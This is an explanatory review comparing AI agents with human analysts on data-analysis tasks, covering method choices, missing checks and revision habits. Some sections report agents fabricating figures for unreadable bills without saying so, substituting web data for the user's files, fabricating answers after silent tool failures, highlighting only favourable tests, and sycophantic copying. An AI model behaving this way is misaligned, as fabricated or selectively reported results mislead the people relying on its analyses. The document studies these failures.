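In the study by Wang and colleagues, agents generally succeeded less often at the skills where their steps matched people's more closely, which suggests that similar outlines don't necessarily lead to similar work.

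| Skill | Tasks | Steps shared | Agents' success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 4 | 90.0% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Computation | 4 | 88.0% | 49.3% | 71.5% |
| Data analysis | 4 | 84.5% | 52.1% | 82.3% |
| Writing | 2 | 80.3% | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| Design | 2 | 72.1% | 60.6% | 91.7% |

Engineering had the highest match and the lowest success rate, partly because agents had trouble setting up software and starting servers. Five skills are too few to show that a closer match makes failure more likely. The match and success figures may also cover different runs, if the match leaves out agents that got stuck. But the table gives no reason to treat matching steps as a sign of good work. In data analysis, agents shared most of people's steps, but their success rate was 30 percentage points lower than people's.

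With a newer model, even a nearly identical method can lead to a different conclusion. On the full minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna regressed the change in each restaurant's employment on whether the restaurant was in New Jersey, controlling for restaurant chain. Card and Krueger had reported almost the same regression in 1994, but they counted managers as employees, which the agent did not. They also controlled for whether the company owned the restaurant, left out restaurants with incomplete data and calculated their standard errors differently.

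The agent estimated that the higher minimum wage had added 2.97 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant (p = 0.025), while Card and Krueger estimated 2.30 (p = 0.055). Both estimates are positive, but only the agent's is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In outline, the two analyses are the same: load the survey, calculate the change in employment, fit the regression and report the result.

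The replays also varied widely from one another. Nearly all the agents inspected the data early and estimated something before writing a script, but only 276 of the 2,985 replays that the researchers could classify (about 9%) ended with the same statistical model and hypothesis as the run on the full data. Some of this variation must come from the data, since each replay used a different set of restaurants.

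A close match shows that an agent completed most of the task in a sensible order. But it is weak evidence that the analysis is sound, because that depends on choices too small to appear in an outline, such as whether to count a manager as an employee or assign a crash to a road.

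## Which methods do models choose, and which do experts use that models do not?

The choices that an outline leaves out are easiest to compare when people and agents test the same hypothesis on the same data. Alizadeh and colleagues made this comparison for the question about immigration and social policy, using 20 human teams and 20 runs each of Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5). Newer ones have since replaced both models.

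In each run, the agent received survey data from five waves between 1985 and 2016 and statistics on each country, but no analysis code. It had to write a plan before running anything, then carry it out and choose a verdict. The instructions required all six outcomes that the human teams could choose from. They also called for a focus on advanced welfare-state democracies and for planned sensitivity analyses, so they partly determined some of the agents' choices.

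### More specifications, not always more variety

Claude Code estimated an average of about 53 specifications per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a human team. The number varied widely between runs. One Claude Code run had 107 specifications, while three Codex runs stopped after two.

Alizadeh and colleagues also calculated how many specifications each plan implied by multiplying its number of outcomes by its number of immigration measures. The average was 20 for Claude Code, 19 for Codex and 10 for the human teams. The instructions explain part of this gap, because six outcomes and the two immigration effects that the agents had to report already make 12 combinations. Claude Code estimated 2.6 times as many specifications as it had planned, and the human teams 1.8 times as many. On average, Codex estimated about as many as it had planned, though individual runs estimated far fewer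 or many more.

A large number of specifications can include many duplicates. Claude Code ran 18 specifications that matched one another on every decision the researchers coded, and Codex ran 17. The largest such group from a human team had three. Most of the agents' duplicates were robustness checks on one preferred specification, so they tested one approach thoroughly rather than trying new ones.

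### Different habits

The table shows how often some of the choices appeared, as a percentage of each group's specifications.

| Choice | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 8% | 84% | 60% |
| Logistic regression | 62% | 0% | 18% |
| Multilevel model | 52% | 0% | 8% |
| Measurement model for the outcome | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| GDP per person as a covariate | 8% | 100% | 100% |
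| Hungary in the sample | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Belgium in the sample | 4% | 69% | 58% |

The human teams usually converted the survey answers to yes or no and fitted a logistic regression, while the agents mostly kept the original answer scale and fitted a linear regression. Claude Code used logistic regression in 70% of its runs but only 18% of its specifications, so it seems to have tried the method as an alternative alongside its main one. The human teams may have preferred logistic regression partly because, before starting their own analyses, they had replicated an earlier study that used it, and some of them probably built on that code. The agents knew of the replication only from their instructions.

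More than half of the human specifications were multilevel models, which account for the tendency of people in the same country to resemble one another. Codex never used a multilevel model, but it clustered the standard errors in 86% of its specifications, which is a different way to account for grouped observations. Only 5% of the human specifications did this.

The measurement models are harder to replace. An analyst who wants a single score for support for social policy can combine a person's answers into an index. A measurement model, such as factor analysis, estimates the attitude behind the answers from how they vary together, and can show that the questions don't all measure the same thing. Codex used a combined score in 43% of its specifications, about twice the human share, but neither agent fitted a measurement model.

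The agents also chose different countries from the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included at least three Eastern European countries, compared with one Codex run and two Claude Code runs. Half of Claude Code's runs used the 13 rich democracies from the earlier study. Neither agent ever included Hungary, Latvia, Slovenia, Croatia or Russia. The instruction to focus on advanced welfare states may be the main reason, so this is weak evidence that the agents tend to leave out Eastern European countries. The agents included some countries that the human teams rarely used, such as Belgium and Austria.

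The workflows also differ in how they use the two main measures of immigration, the share of residents born abroad (the stock) and yearly net migration (the flow). Claude Code's main specification normally included both, so each estimate showed the effect of one while holding the other constant. Codex normally used one at a time, on the grounds that the two may be too closely correlated to separate. Alizadeh and colleagues report that no human specification had both as main variables, and they call the joint approach absent from human practice. However, 32% of the human specifications included the other measure as a control. Calling it a control doesn't change the regression equation, so the human teams were closer to Claude Code than that description suggests.

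Of the 174 coded decisions, 32 appeared in human specifications but in neither agent's. These included the use of Eastern European countries, measurement models, Bayesian estimation, and the unemployment rate as a covariate. Only four decisions were common in both agents' work and rare in people's: ordinary linear regression, GDP per person, the inclusion of Belgium, and an outcome with more than two categories. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a decision had to appear in at least half of each agent's specifications to be among the four, but in only one human specification to be among the 32. The catalog of decisions also came from the human teams' work, so it may omit methods that only an agent would use.

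All 40 agent plans proposed comparing different sources of immigration statistics, and 90% of Claude Code's plans proposed leaving out one country at a time to see whether the result held. None of the human plans mentioned either check. But the researchers searched only the human teams' descriptions of their models, which may not list every robustness check, while the agents were instructed to include them.

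Models may also plan a method and then rarely use it. Ordered logit, a regression for answers with a natural order such as "agree" and "strongly agree", appeared in 90% of Claude Code's plans and 40% of Codex's. But ordered logit and similar methods made up only 6% of Claude Code's specifications and none of Codex's. No human plan named ordered logit, though 2.5% of the human specifications used a method of this type.

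These percentages are approximate, because the text search that identified the agents' choices made clear mistakes. It found no Claude Code specification with both immigration measures, even though the agent usually included both. It also labeled 61% of Claude Code's specifications as coming from runs that supported the hypothesis. When the researchers read the conclusions, they found that only 2 of the 20 runs supported it, and two runs could not have produced so many specifications. Small differences in the table mean little, but the widest gaps are probably real, since a country or a covariate is easy to find in code.

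### Different methods, similar estimates

Although the agents' habits were different, Codex's specifications were about as similar to human ones as human specifications were to each other, with a median Jaccard index of 0.45 in both cases. Claude Code's were less similar to the human ones, with a median of 0.38. No agent specification had an index above 0.75 with a human one, so none matched exactly. An exact match requires agreement on all 174 decisions, so a single decision that the text search always missed would prevent one.

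The agents' estimates differed less from the human teams' than their methods did. In every group, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero (58.5% for the human teams, 60.8% for Codex and 76.8% for Claude Code). When Alizadeh and colleagues compared the distributions for each outcome, neither agent differed significantly from the human teams on jobs, unemployment or income differences. Codex differed on old-age support, and Claude Code differed on housing and health, where its estimates were more tightly grouped.

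Both agents differed from the human teams on the combined score. The researchers suspect the agents built the score from a more uniform set of questions, while the human teams relied more on theory. The lack of measurement models fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

Claude Code rarely found a positive effect that many human teams found. Among the human specifications, 19.4% showed that immigration significantly increases support for social policy, the opposite of the hypothesis, compared with 15.8% of Codex's and only 3.8% of Claude Code's. The agents had access to the web, so their estimates may not be fully independent of the human ones. In a separate experiment, changing Claude Code's instructions affected its verdicts much more than its estimates.

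Even the most influential decisions explain little of the variation in this project's estimates. Fifteen of them accounted for about 2% of the variance within a single human team's work, 1% within a Claude Code run and 22% within a Codex run. Codex changed fewer things at once, which may make the effect of each change easier to see.

### When one fork decides the answer

On some questions, a single choice matters far more. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trades and price quotes for a fund that follows the S&P 500 stock index, about seven billion rows. 100 agents used Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used the larger Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about market trends, following the design of the finance project with 164 human teams. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human project took roughly 27 person-years. The agents worked in isolation because,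 in trial runs without it, they had found and copied each other's results.

One hypothesis was that trading volume had not changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by a median of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true, because higher share prices can raise the dollar value of trading even as fewer shares change hands. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variance across the agents. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so readers could not tell from the usual margin of error that another reasonable analyst would report the opposite trend.

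The 95% figure is the highest of the six. The choice between a logarithmic and an ordinary scale explained 88% of the variance in estimates of the quoted spread, which is the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell. But those estimates hardly differed, so the choice mattered little in practice. For market efficiency, realized spreads and volatility, the most influential choice explained only 14% to 21% of the variance. Even there, a small computational choice could reverse a result. Some agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next. The median change they found was +1.6% a year if they ignored the sign of the autocorrelation and −0.6% if they kept it.

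The choice often depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price movements over short and long intervals. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six hypotheses. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents with older OpenAI models, and all but one of them measured volume in shares. The 25th and 75th percentiles of the Codex estimates were therefore 1.7 percentage points apart, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents.

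### Review and imitation

After the independent analyses, two other agents reviewed each report, and the original agent revised it. In response, 42% of the agents changed at least one measure, but the reviews did not produce agreement. The interquartile range moved by less than 11% on every hypothesis, and agents were no more likely to move their estimates toward the median than away from it.

Each agent then saw the five highest-rated reports and revised its work again. This time, the spread of estimates fell by 80% to 99% within the measures that the agents were converging on. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratios used in the top reports.

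The volume results suggest that the agents were copying. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. If 90 agents started with dollars and 60 with shares, as in the first stage, those rates would leave about 52 with dollars and 98 with shares, so the group would still be split even though most agents had switched. Agents that had found a good argument for one measure would have had no reason to switch to the other.

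Gao and Xiao attribute the switching to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what others seem to want, but the experiment is clearer evidence of the switching than of its cause. The human finance teams also saw the five best papers, and their estimates moved closer together too. Some teams may have been persuaded and others may have copied, and we can't tell which from the smaller spread alone.

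### The method that the agents never used

All 150 Claude agents measured change by fitting a trend line to the data. In the human finance project, 58% of the teams instead averaged the percentage changes from one period to the next. The two methods can give very different answers, because the average percentage change can be positive even when the quantity ends where it started.

Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions may have favored trend lines by asking for an average change per year and a test of whether it differed from zero. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the human teams had studied a different market with partly different hypotheses.

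In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared GPT-5.2 directly with the human teams by having it carry out their original task 158 times, with the same six hypotheses and trade records. The prompt combined the human teams' instructions and included an example in which a measure that goes from 1 to 2 has changed by 100%, which if anything points toward relative changes. GPT-5.2 still fitted a trend in all 158 runs on both hypotheses for which the researchers report detailed choices. About 35% of the human teams fitted a trend, and about 60% used relative changes.

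People with much the same instructions mostly chose the other method, so instructions alone don't explain the difference. Not all language models avoid relative changes for market efficiency, either. Huang and colleagues pooled 620 runs from GPT-5.2 and three earlier OpenAI models, and 169 of them used relative changes. None of the 169 were GPT-5.2's, so the earlier models must have used the method in about 37% of their runs.

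GPT-5.2 also did less to clean the data. About a third of the human teams removed or limited outliers, and about a quarter dropped trades near the opening and close of the market when they studied efficiency. The model did neither in any run. However, the data were confidential, so the model worked from a written description and the first few lines of one file. The researchers ran the program it wrote, and the model received feedback only if the program failed or left out results. A person who never saw the data might not have looked for outliers either. The model also almost never analyzed daily figures, which about a third of the human teams did, perhaps partly because the prompt required it to process the files month by month.

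The researchers learned the human teams' choices from a survey, but they used GPT-5.2 to classify the choices in its own code. GPT-5.2 had to pick the closest option from a fixed list even when none really matched, which may have hidden some unusual choices.

### Narrower choices and scattered results

A narrower set of methods should give a narrower range of estimates, and on some hypotheses it did. For the share of trading volume that came from clients, the interquartile range was 0.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 1.2 for the human teams. For market efficiency, it was 4.2 and 6.7. The model's interquartile range was clearly smaller on only three of the six hypotheses, although Huang and colleagues describe its results as less dispersed on most. The model did produce fewer extreme results, with a smaller distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles than the human teams on five hypotheses.

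The exception was the share of client trades that used market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. At least a tenth of the model's estimates showed this share growing by 120% a year or more. When Huang and colleagues recalculated all the results from a common list of forks, the model's interquartile range for market orders fell to zero, so the spread came mostly from details of the code that were not on the list. One possible cause is that the field identifying market orders became available only in November 2009. A program that counted the earlier months as having no market orders would find an enormous increase.

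When recalculated with the common list of forks, the model's estimates varied less than the human teams' on all six hypotheses. Their medians also differed. For the change in market efficiency, the median was +3.5% a year for the model and −4.8% for the human teams, and the choice between trends and relative changes contributed most to this gap. The medians of the estimates the two groups originally reported were much closer, at −0.2% and −1.1%. The recalculation therefore shows which choices make the groups' estimates differ, but it exaggerates the difference between their original answers.

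Huang and colleagues use "errors" in their title to mean differences from the human teams' results, without assuming that the human teams were right. GPT-5.2 fitted trends, which avoided the distortion that comes from averaging daily relative changes. The differences remained when the researchers compared the model with only the highest-quality human work, but just eight teams met their criteria.

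### Do models make research more uniform?

Alizadeh and colleagues discuss several versions of researchers' concern that widespread use of a few AI systems will make everyone's work more alike. When many decisions depend on the same model, they can all go wrong in the same way. In one experiment, ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but more similar to one another. Researchers also fear that scientists will explore fewer methods and theories while believing they understand more.

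Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the fear that agents will make analyses more uniform, because Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and Claude Code exceeded it. This is true of the number of specifications, but the number that one run produces is a poor measure of uniformity. If a thousand researchers used the same agent, the uniformity of their analyses would depend on how much their runs differed. The median similarity (Jaccard index) between two Codex specifications was 0.70, with most pairs coming from different runs, compared with 0.45 between two human specifications. By this measure, Codex was considerably more uniform than the human teams, while Claude Code, also at about 0.45, was as varied as they were.

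Bertran and colleagues found that AI analysts' estimates varied widely on three datasets, and that independent runs often reached opposite conclusions. In the finance studies, most human teams preferred a method that the agents never tried in hundreds of runs. These results are compatible because agents can disagree sharply about which measure to use and still all analyze their chosen measure with a trend line.

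The comparisons suggest that agents add variety when a change takes only another line of code, such as a new data source or a robustness check that leaves out one country. They seem to lose variety when an analyst has to approach the problem differently, for example by asking whether six survey questions measure one attitude. This pattern is tentative because it comes from three studies, and in two of them the instructions or lack of data access could explain some of the missing methods.

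Using several models recovers some of the variety in methods. A researcher who ran only Opus 4.6 on the market data would not see autocorrelation used, but adding Sonnet 4.6 would reveal it. Neither model used the relative-change method, though running one of the earlier OpenAI models might have uncovered it.

Uniform method choices do the most harm when people mistake them for evidence that a result is robust. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 34 of 35 Codex runs measured trading volume by counting shares. A researcher who relied on those runs to check a result would see near-unanimous agreement on that measure and could easily miss that the amount of money changing hands had grown. Running the same agent another hundred times would probably make the finding look even more secure.

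## Which checks do models leave out, and which assumptions do they leave unstated?

Analysts need checks to find mistakes that every version of an analysis shares, such as an error in the data file, because rerunning the analysis with a different method won't reveal them. There are three main kinds of checks. A data check tests whether the values mean what the analyst thinks they mean. A method check tests whether the data meet the assumptions of the statistical method. An output check tests whether the result is plausible and came from the data.

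When a check is missing from a report, the agent may never have run it, may have run it without reporting it, or may have found a problem and carried on. Usually only the code and logs can show which happened.

Most of the studies on this subject tested only models. They can show what models miss, but not whether people would miss less.

### Checking what the data mean

Survey files often use an unlikely number to record that someone didn't answer. In the 1996 wave of the survey behind the immigration question, the household income column uses 999,996 for this. A program that averages the column will treat the code as an income of almost a million.

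Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people took the survey. Of these, 980 reported incomes averaging 30,000, and 20 gave no answer. If the analyst leaves the codes in, the mean is

$$\frac{980 \times 30{,}000 + 20 \times 999{,}996}{1{,}000} \approx 49{,}400$$

The codes for 2% of the respondents raise the mean by 65%, and they distort a regression even more. If the real incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000, the 20 codes produce about 99% of the column's variance, so an analyst who tries to control for income would mostly be controlling for whether people answered the question. The script runs without an error message, but checking the column's largest value would reveal the problem. The analyst would then have to decide whether to drop the 20 people or estimate their incomes, and either choice can be defensible.

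Alizadeh and colleagues came across this code while testing whether Claude Code and Codex could reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan, which the human teams had also replicated. Each agent made ten attempts with each of five sets of materials, which ranged from the research question alone to the full replication package. An exact match required the same odds ratio and z-score to three decimal places and the same significance stars.

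Codex matched about 1% of the coefficients exactly when given a description of the methods but no results or code, and Claude Code matched fewer. Adding the published results raised Codex's average to 39.4%, but Claude Code's stayed below 1%. With the original code, both agents reproduced the published numbers, apart from a misprint in the original paper that gave one result two significance stars instead of one. Given only the methods, Claude Code got both direction and significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%. Both agents did so for more than 91% once they had more information.

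The researchers traced many of the mismatches to four choices that neither the 2014 paper nor its supplement explains:

- how to treat the 999,996 code
- how to classify people outside the labor force as self-employed or not
- how to group the education codes
- which country to use as the baseline

Runs made different choices, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome. Alizadeh and colleagues mostly blame the original documentation, which seems fair, since a person without the code would have had to guess too. The test doesn't prove that any agent overlooked the 999,996 code, because an agent that noticed it still had to decide how to handle it. The education codes are a doubtful example, because the agents' instructions included a mapping for them. But a reader who saw only the coefficients couldn't tell how an agent had handled any of these issues.

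On the broader immigration question, the agents planned more robustness checks than the human teams did, which suggests that agents do check their work. But many of those checks wouldn't catch missing-value codes treated as real incomes. If an agent leaves out one country at a time, almost all of the new estimates still use the bad incomes.

The layout of a spreadsheet can also mislead an agent, because one sheet may hold several tables, or a grid may really be a list of pairs. In *Walk Before You Run*, Yuan, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to describe messy workbooks before analyzing them, including what tables they contained and how the tables were linked. The workbooks came from 12 tasks in the DSBench benchmark and from a real study of vitamin D.

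The models were better at reading the visible tables than at working out the structure behind them. In a workbook about vehicle depots, Claude listed one link between tables where the answer key has five. In a workbook about football, GPT-5.4 missed a table of bonuses for pairs of teams because the workbook showed it as a grid.

Models often analyzed the workbook better when they started with a description of it. On nine questions about the depots, Claude answered six correctly from the raw files, seven after writing its own description, and all nine when the researchers supplied a correct one. Gemini also answered six correctly from the raw files, but it got all nine right with its own description and only seven with the supplied one, so a model may not use a correct description well. With nine questions, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

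Yuan and colleagues cite interviews in which 18 professional analysts described how they explore data. The only goal all their analyses shared was learning the data's structure and quality. However, Yuan and colleagues didn't ask people to describe the workbooks in their own study. On DSBench's own questions, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent scored 89.9%, compared with 64.1% for people, so a weak grasp of structure doesn't necessarily lead to worse answers than a person would give.

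Some data checks are as simple as counting rows. In a case from *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, an agent left out two required data sources and analyzed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. The omission biased the sample and invalidated the rest of the analysis.

Sometimes a data check should lead the analyst to stop. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions with clear answers and damaged the data until no reliable answer remained. For example, they deleted a necessary column or entered conflicting values for the same fact. A model earned full credit if it refused to answer or asked for clarification and gave the right reason. It earned half credit if it noticed the problem but answered anyway.

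The best of the eight models, GPT-5.5, averaged 24.2% on these 1,205 questions. Models often replaced the missing evidence with a plausible assumption and kept computing. They rarely noticed conflicting values, perhaps because a program can use either value without failing. Ten experts reviewed the questions, but no person took the test.

### Checking whether the method fits

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 had to test whether the number of mutations in a tumor is related to the tumor's purity, which is the share of cancer cells in the sample. The model identified a few extreme outliers but fitted a linear regression anyway. The outliers produced a highly significant result, because a tumor with an enormous number of mutations has a lot of influence on a regression line. A Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values and so ranks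 such a tumor just one place above the next, found no significant relationship.

The example comes from P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis tests based on published research and teaching materials in economics, biology and medicine. The agent must choose a method, calculate a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Each hard task either requires a method with demanding assumptions or contains a trap that the researchers added to the data. The table compares GPT-5.4 with Fisher-R1-14B, a much smaller model that Miao and colleagues trained for hypothesis testing.

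| Model and measure | Easy tasks (203) | Hard tasks (222) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, correct conclusion | 92.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4, correct conclusion and close p-value | 64.7% | 30.5% |
| Fisher-R1-14B, correct conclusion | 87.4% | 65.8% |
| Fisher-R1-14B, correct conclusion and close p-value | 64.2% | 33.0% |

Flipping a coin would give the correct conclusion half the time, so 58.3% is a poor score. The scores for close p-values are harder to interpret. If the reference p-value is 0.01, the agent's must be between about 0.002 and 0.038 to count as close. Each task has only one reference analysis, and many-analyst studies suggest that competent analysts would often get p-values outside that range. Experts checked the answer key, but nobody measured how well people do on the tasks.

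The training of Fisher-R1 also suggests that including a step for checking assumptions isn't enough for a model to reach correct conclusions. The smaller, 7B version first learned to imitate analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which included such a step. Its rate of correct conclusions on hard tasks didn't improve (33.5%, compared with 37.5% before training). The rate rose to 63.4% only after a second stage of training that rewarded accurate p-values and correct conclusions. The second stage alone gave 52.3%, so imitation did help when combined with it.

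Models can also have trouble running the method checks. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 404 questions across 18 statistical topics. GPT-5.1 scored 68.6% overall but 45% on its weakest topic, tests of variance, which analysts use to check whether groups are equally spread out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.3% overall but 33.3% on its weakest topic, tests of whether data follow a particular distribution, such as the normal distribution. Many common methods assume equal spread, a particular distribution, or both.

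These two topics had only 20 and 30 questions, no people took this test either, and newer models have since replaced both models tested. The questions also mostly specify what to test, so they don't measure whether a model would run the check unprompted. Some of the errors have nothing to do with statistics, since DeepSeek-V3's score on the questions that came with a dataset rose from 53.5% to 85.4% when the researchers ran it in different agent software. But in 38 cases where DeepSeek-V3 failed and another model succeeded, 74% of the errors were statistical, such as choosing the wrong test or misreading a p-value.

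### Finding a problem and carrying on

*DMAIC-Bench* measures what agents do after a check fails. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, where standard rules specify which checks an engineer must pass before continuing an analysis. For example, before investigating why parts vary in size, an engineer must test the measuring instrument. The instrument should contribute no more than 30% of the variation in the measurements and should distinguish at least five size categories. Otherwise, the measured differences between parts may be mostly measurement error.

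The benchmark includes matched versions of the same decision, with data that pass the check in one version and fail it in another. An agent therefore can't do well by always continuing or always stopping. Across 13 models, agents made the correct choice 92% of the time when the data passed and 19% when the data failed.

Agents often ran a check correctly and still took the wrong route. Among the decisions where the data failed the check, the scoring software could confirm that the agent had reported the correct check values in 272. Agents took the wrong route in 201 of these, and in 174 of those 201, they had run the check before the analysis that its result ruled out.

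Running an invalid analysis is less serious than relying on it, but the software counted an error even if the agent left the invalid result out of its report. Certified quality experts therefore reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents. Their reviews suggest that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where a check had failed (interval 31% to 61%).

The default instructions didn't say that stopping early counted as completing the task. When the researchers added this, the top-ranked agent's score on failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its score on passed checks fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 agents stayed below 50% on failed checks. The experts didn't attempt the tasks, so we don't know how often an engineer facing a deadline would also continue.

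An agent can also run several tests and emphasize the most favorable one. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) observed this behavior and also saw agents read too much into estimates that weren't significant. If the report leaves out the other tests, readers can't tell that the results disagreed. People leave out checks too. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the human teams' unplanned specifications to undocumented robustness checks.

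### Predicting the wrong quantity

An analysis can pass every statistical test and still answer the wrong question. Problem formulation means turning a practical goal into a quantity that the data can provide, and it often depends on unstated assumptions.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) studies a common difficulty that arises at a child-welfare hotline. Workers there decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely harm is if nobody steps in. Because harm is hard to observe, the study uses a new report within six months (a re-referral) as a stand-in. But the records show what happened after past decisions, and in many cases someone did step in. The table gives an invented example.

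| Type of family | Re-referral risk without investigation | Re-referral risk with investigation | Share investigated in the past | Re-referral rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Without help, family A is in much more danger than family B. A predictive model trained on all the records would still rank family B as the higher risk, because the past investigations worked so well that they made family A look safe.

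Let $X$ be what the hotline knows about a family, $Y$ the recorded outcome, and $T$ whether an investigation took place (1 if it did, 0 if not). The workers need the expected value of $Y(0)$, the outcome without an investigation. Under certain assumptions,

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y \mid X, T = 0]$$

The analyst can therefore train the predictive model only on cases that nobody investigated. This assumes that such cases exist for every type of family and that, among families that look the same in the data, the decision to investigate had nothing to do with the underlying risk. If workers investigated the type A families that sounded worst on the phone, the type A families left in the training data would be safer than the average for their type, and the model's risk predictions for type A would be too low.

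Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for this problem and similar ones in healthcare and job training. Each model wrote its code in a single response and didn't run it, so the study didn't test agents. The table shows how often the code tried to estimate the right quantity.

| Information in the request | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
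| No guidance | Six earlier models | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance | Five newer models | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Six earlier models | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Five newer models | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could write the right code, but in two of the three settings they usually needed a hint. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on the job-training data because those data are famous in research on cause and effect, and the models may have learned from that work.

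Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses acknowledged that past decisions affect outcomes but didn't account for this in the code. Most of these (63 of 86) explicitly warned that the code didn't predict the risk without intervention. Such a warning is reasonable when the request doesn't say which quantity the user wants, but it helps only if the user reads it before using the predictions.

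The models were worse at stating assumptions. When the request told them to train only on cases without an intervention, nearly all of them did. But only 2.4% of the earlier models' correct responses and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption that makes this approach valid. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception in child welfare, where it named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses. Another model graded the responses, and its labels agreed closely with one researcher's. The study has no human comparison, so we don't know how many analysts would state these assumptions without being asked.

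Sometimes the most important variable isn't in the table, and an analyst needs to know the subject to look for it. *Can Agentic AI Match the Performance of Human Data Scientists?* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,000 fictional home-insurance policies whose losses depended heavily on roof condition, which only aerial images showed. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking of the policies and 1 is a perfect one, predictions from the table alone scored 0.38. Adding the true roof condition raised the score to 0.83.

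Luo and colleagues tested neither AI agents nor human data scientists, though they conclude that agentic AI can't match human data scientists in this setting. They represented agentic AI with a random forest, a standard predictive model, using only the table, and data scientists with the same kind of model given information from the images. In one version of the second model, GPT-4o-mini, itself a language model, supplied the roof conditions, and the score was 0.73. The experiment shows how much an analyst would lose by ignoring the images, but it gives no evidence that an agent would ignore them.

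### Checking that the output is real

In the study by Wang and colleagues, an agent made up figures for bills it couldn't read and didn't mention the problem, even in its recorded reasoning. Comparing a few numbers with their source would have exposed this, but confirming that the file existed, a common check among the agents, would not have.

Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. The reports were public, so this may have done no harm, but replacing a company's private data in this way could be a serious problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to make things up if it rewards a finished file without checking how the agent made it.

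Agents seem more likely to fabricate results when a tool fails without a clear error. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents received partial or garbled data in 609 runs. They retried the request at most once in 554 of those runs, and 27.8% of the 554 ended in a fabricated answer. The rate was only 11% to 15% when a tool denied access outright. Unlike a permission error, an incomplete table can look like valid data. Tool builders can reduce this risk by returning a clear error instead of an incomplete file.

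The bills are one of the few cases where models are compared directly with people, and Wang and colleagues describe reading them as trivial for people. But people overlook problems too. Most of the professionals in the exercise that Zhao and colleagues ran missed the problem with the canceled flights.

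## How do models and experts revise their work over a long project?

An analyst who misses a problem on the first attempt can still find it while revising, and long projects go through dozens of revisions. The best record of how people and agents revise comes from Yan and colleagues, who compared 430 human trajectories with 207 agent trajectories across seven Kaggle competitions.

The sample of 207 agent trajectories is smaller than it looks. Codex produced 18 of them, seven with a special prompt. The other 189 are branches from 13 MLEvolve searches, because the researchers counted each path through a search as a trajectory. Most of their comparisons of behavior use ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve searches, each limited to 12 hours.

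One Kaggle Grandmaster's project to predict how hard a text is to read gives an idea of how people revise. Partway through, the competitor switched to RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, and repaired the code that restored its weights, which cut the prediction error from 0.535 to 0.509. The competitor next added noise to the training targets. After the competitor corrected how the code read the validation labels, the error fell to 0.499, the lowest of the project. Training for longer raised it to 0.506.

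Edits that explicitly fixed errors made up 11.1% of human edits but only 1.5% of Codex's. Part of this gap probably exists because the researchers counted an agent's version only if it produced a submission, so any repairs before that point don't appear as separate edits.

### Changing direction

A pivot is an edit that changes a solution's backbone (its main model), data representation, training objective, or validation scheme. People pivoted on 25% of their edits, Codex on 9%, and MLEvolve on 58%. People still pivoted about three times as often as Codex when the researchers matched versions whose code was in a similar state.

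The Codex figure is uncertain. In the run-by-run counts, 2.8% of its 1,695 edits were pivots. Two very short runs, with 15 edits between them, had pivot rates of around 60%, while none of the six longest exceeded 4.8%. By either overall figure, though, Codex pivoted much less than people did.

Yan and colleagues tested whether pivots helped by scoring the three edits after each one, counting an improvement as +1 and a setback as −1. People averaged +0.089, or about nine more improvements than setbacks per hundred edits. MLEvolve averaged −0.008, so its improvements and setbacks were about equally common. Codex rarely pivoted, but when it did, it gained about as much as people did.

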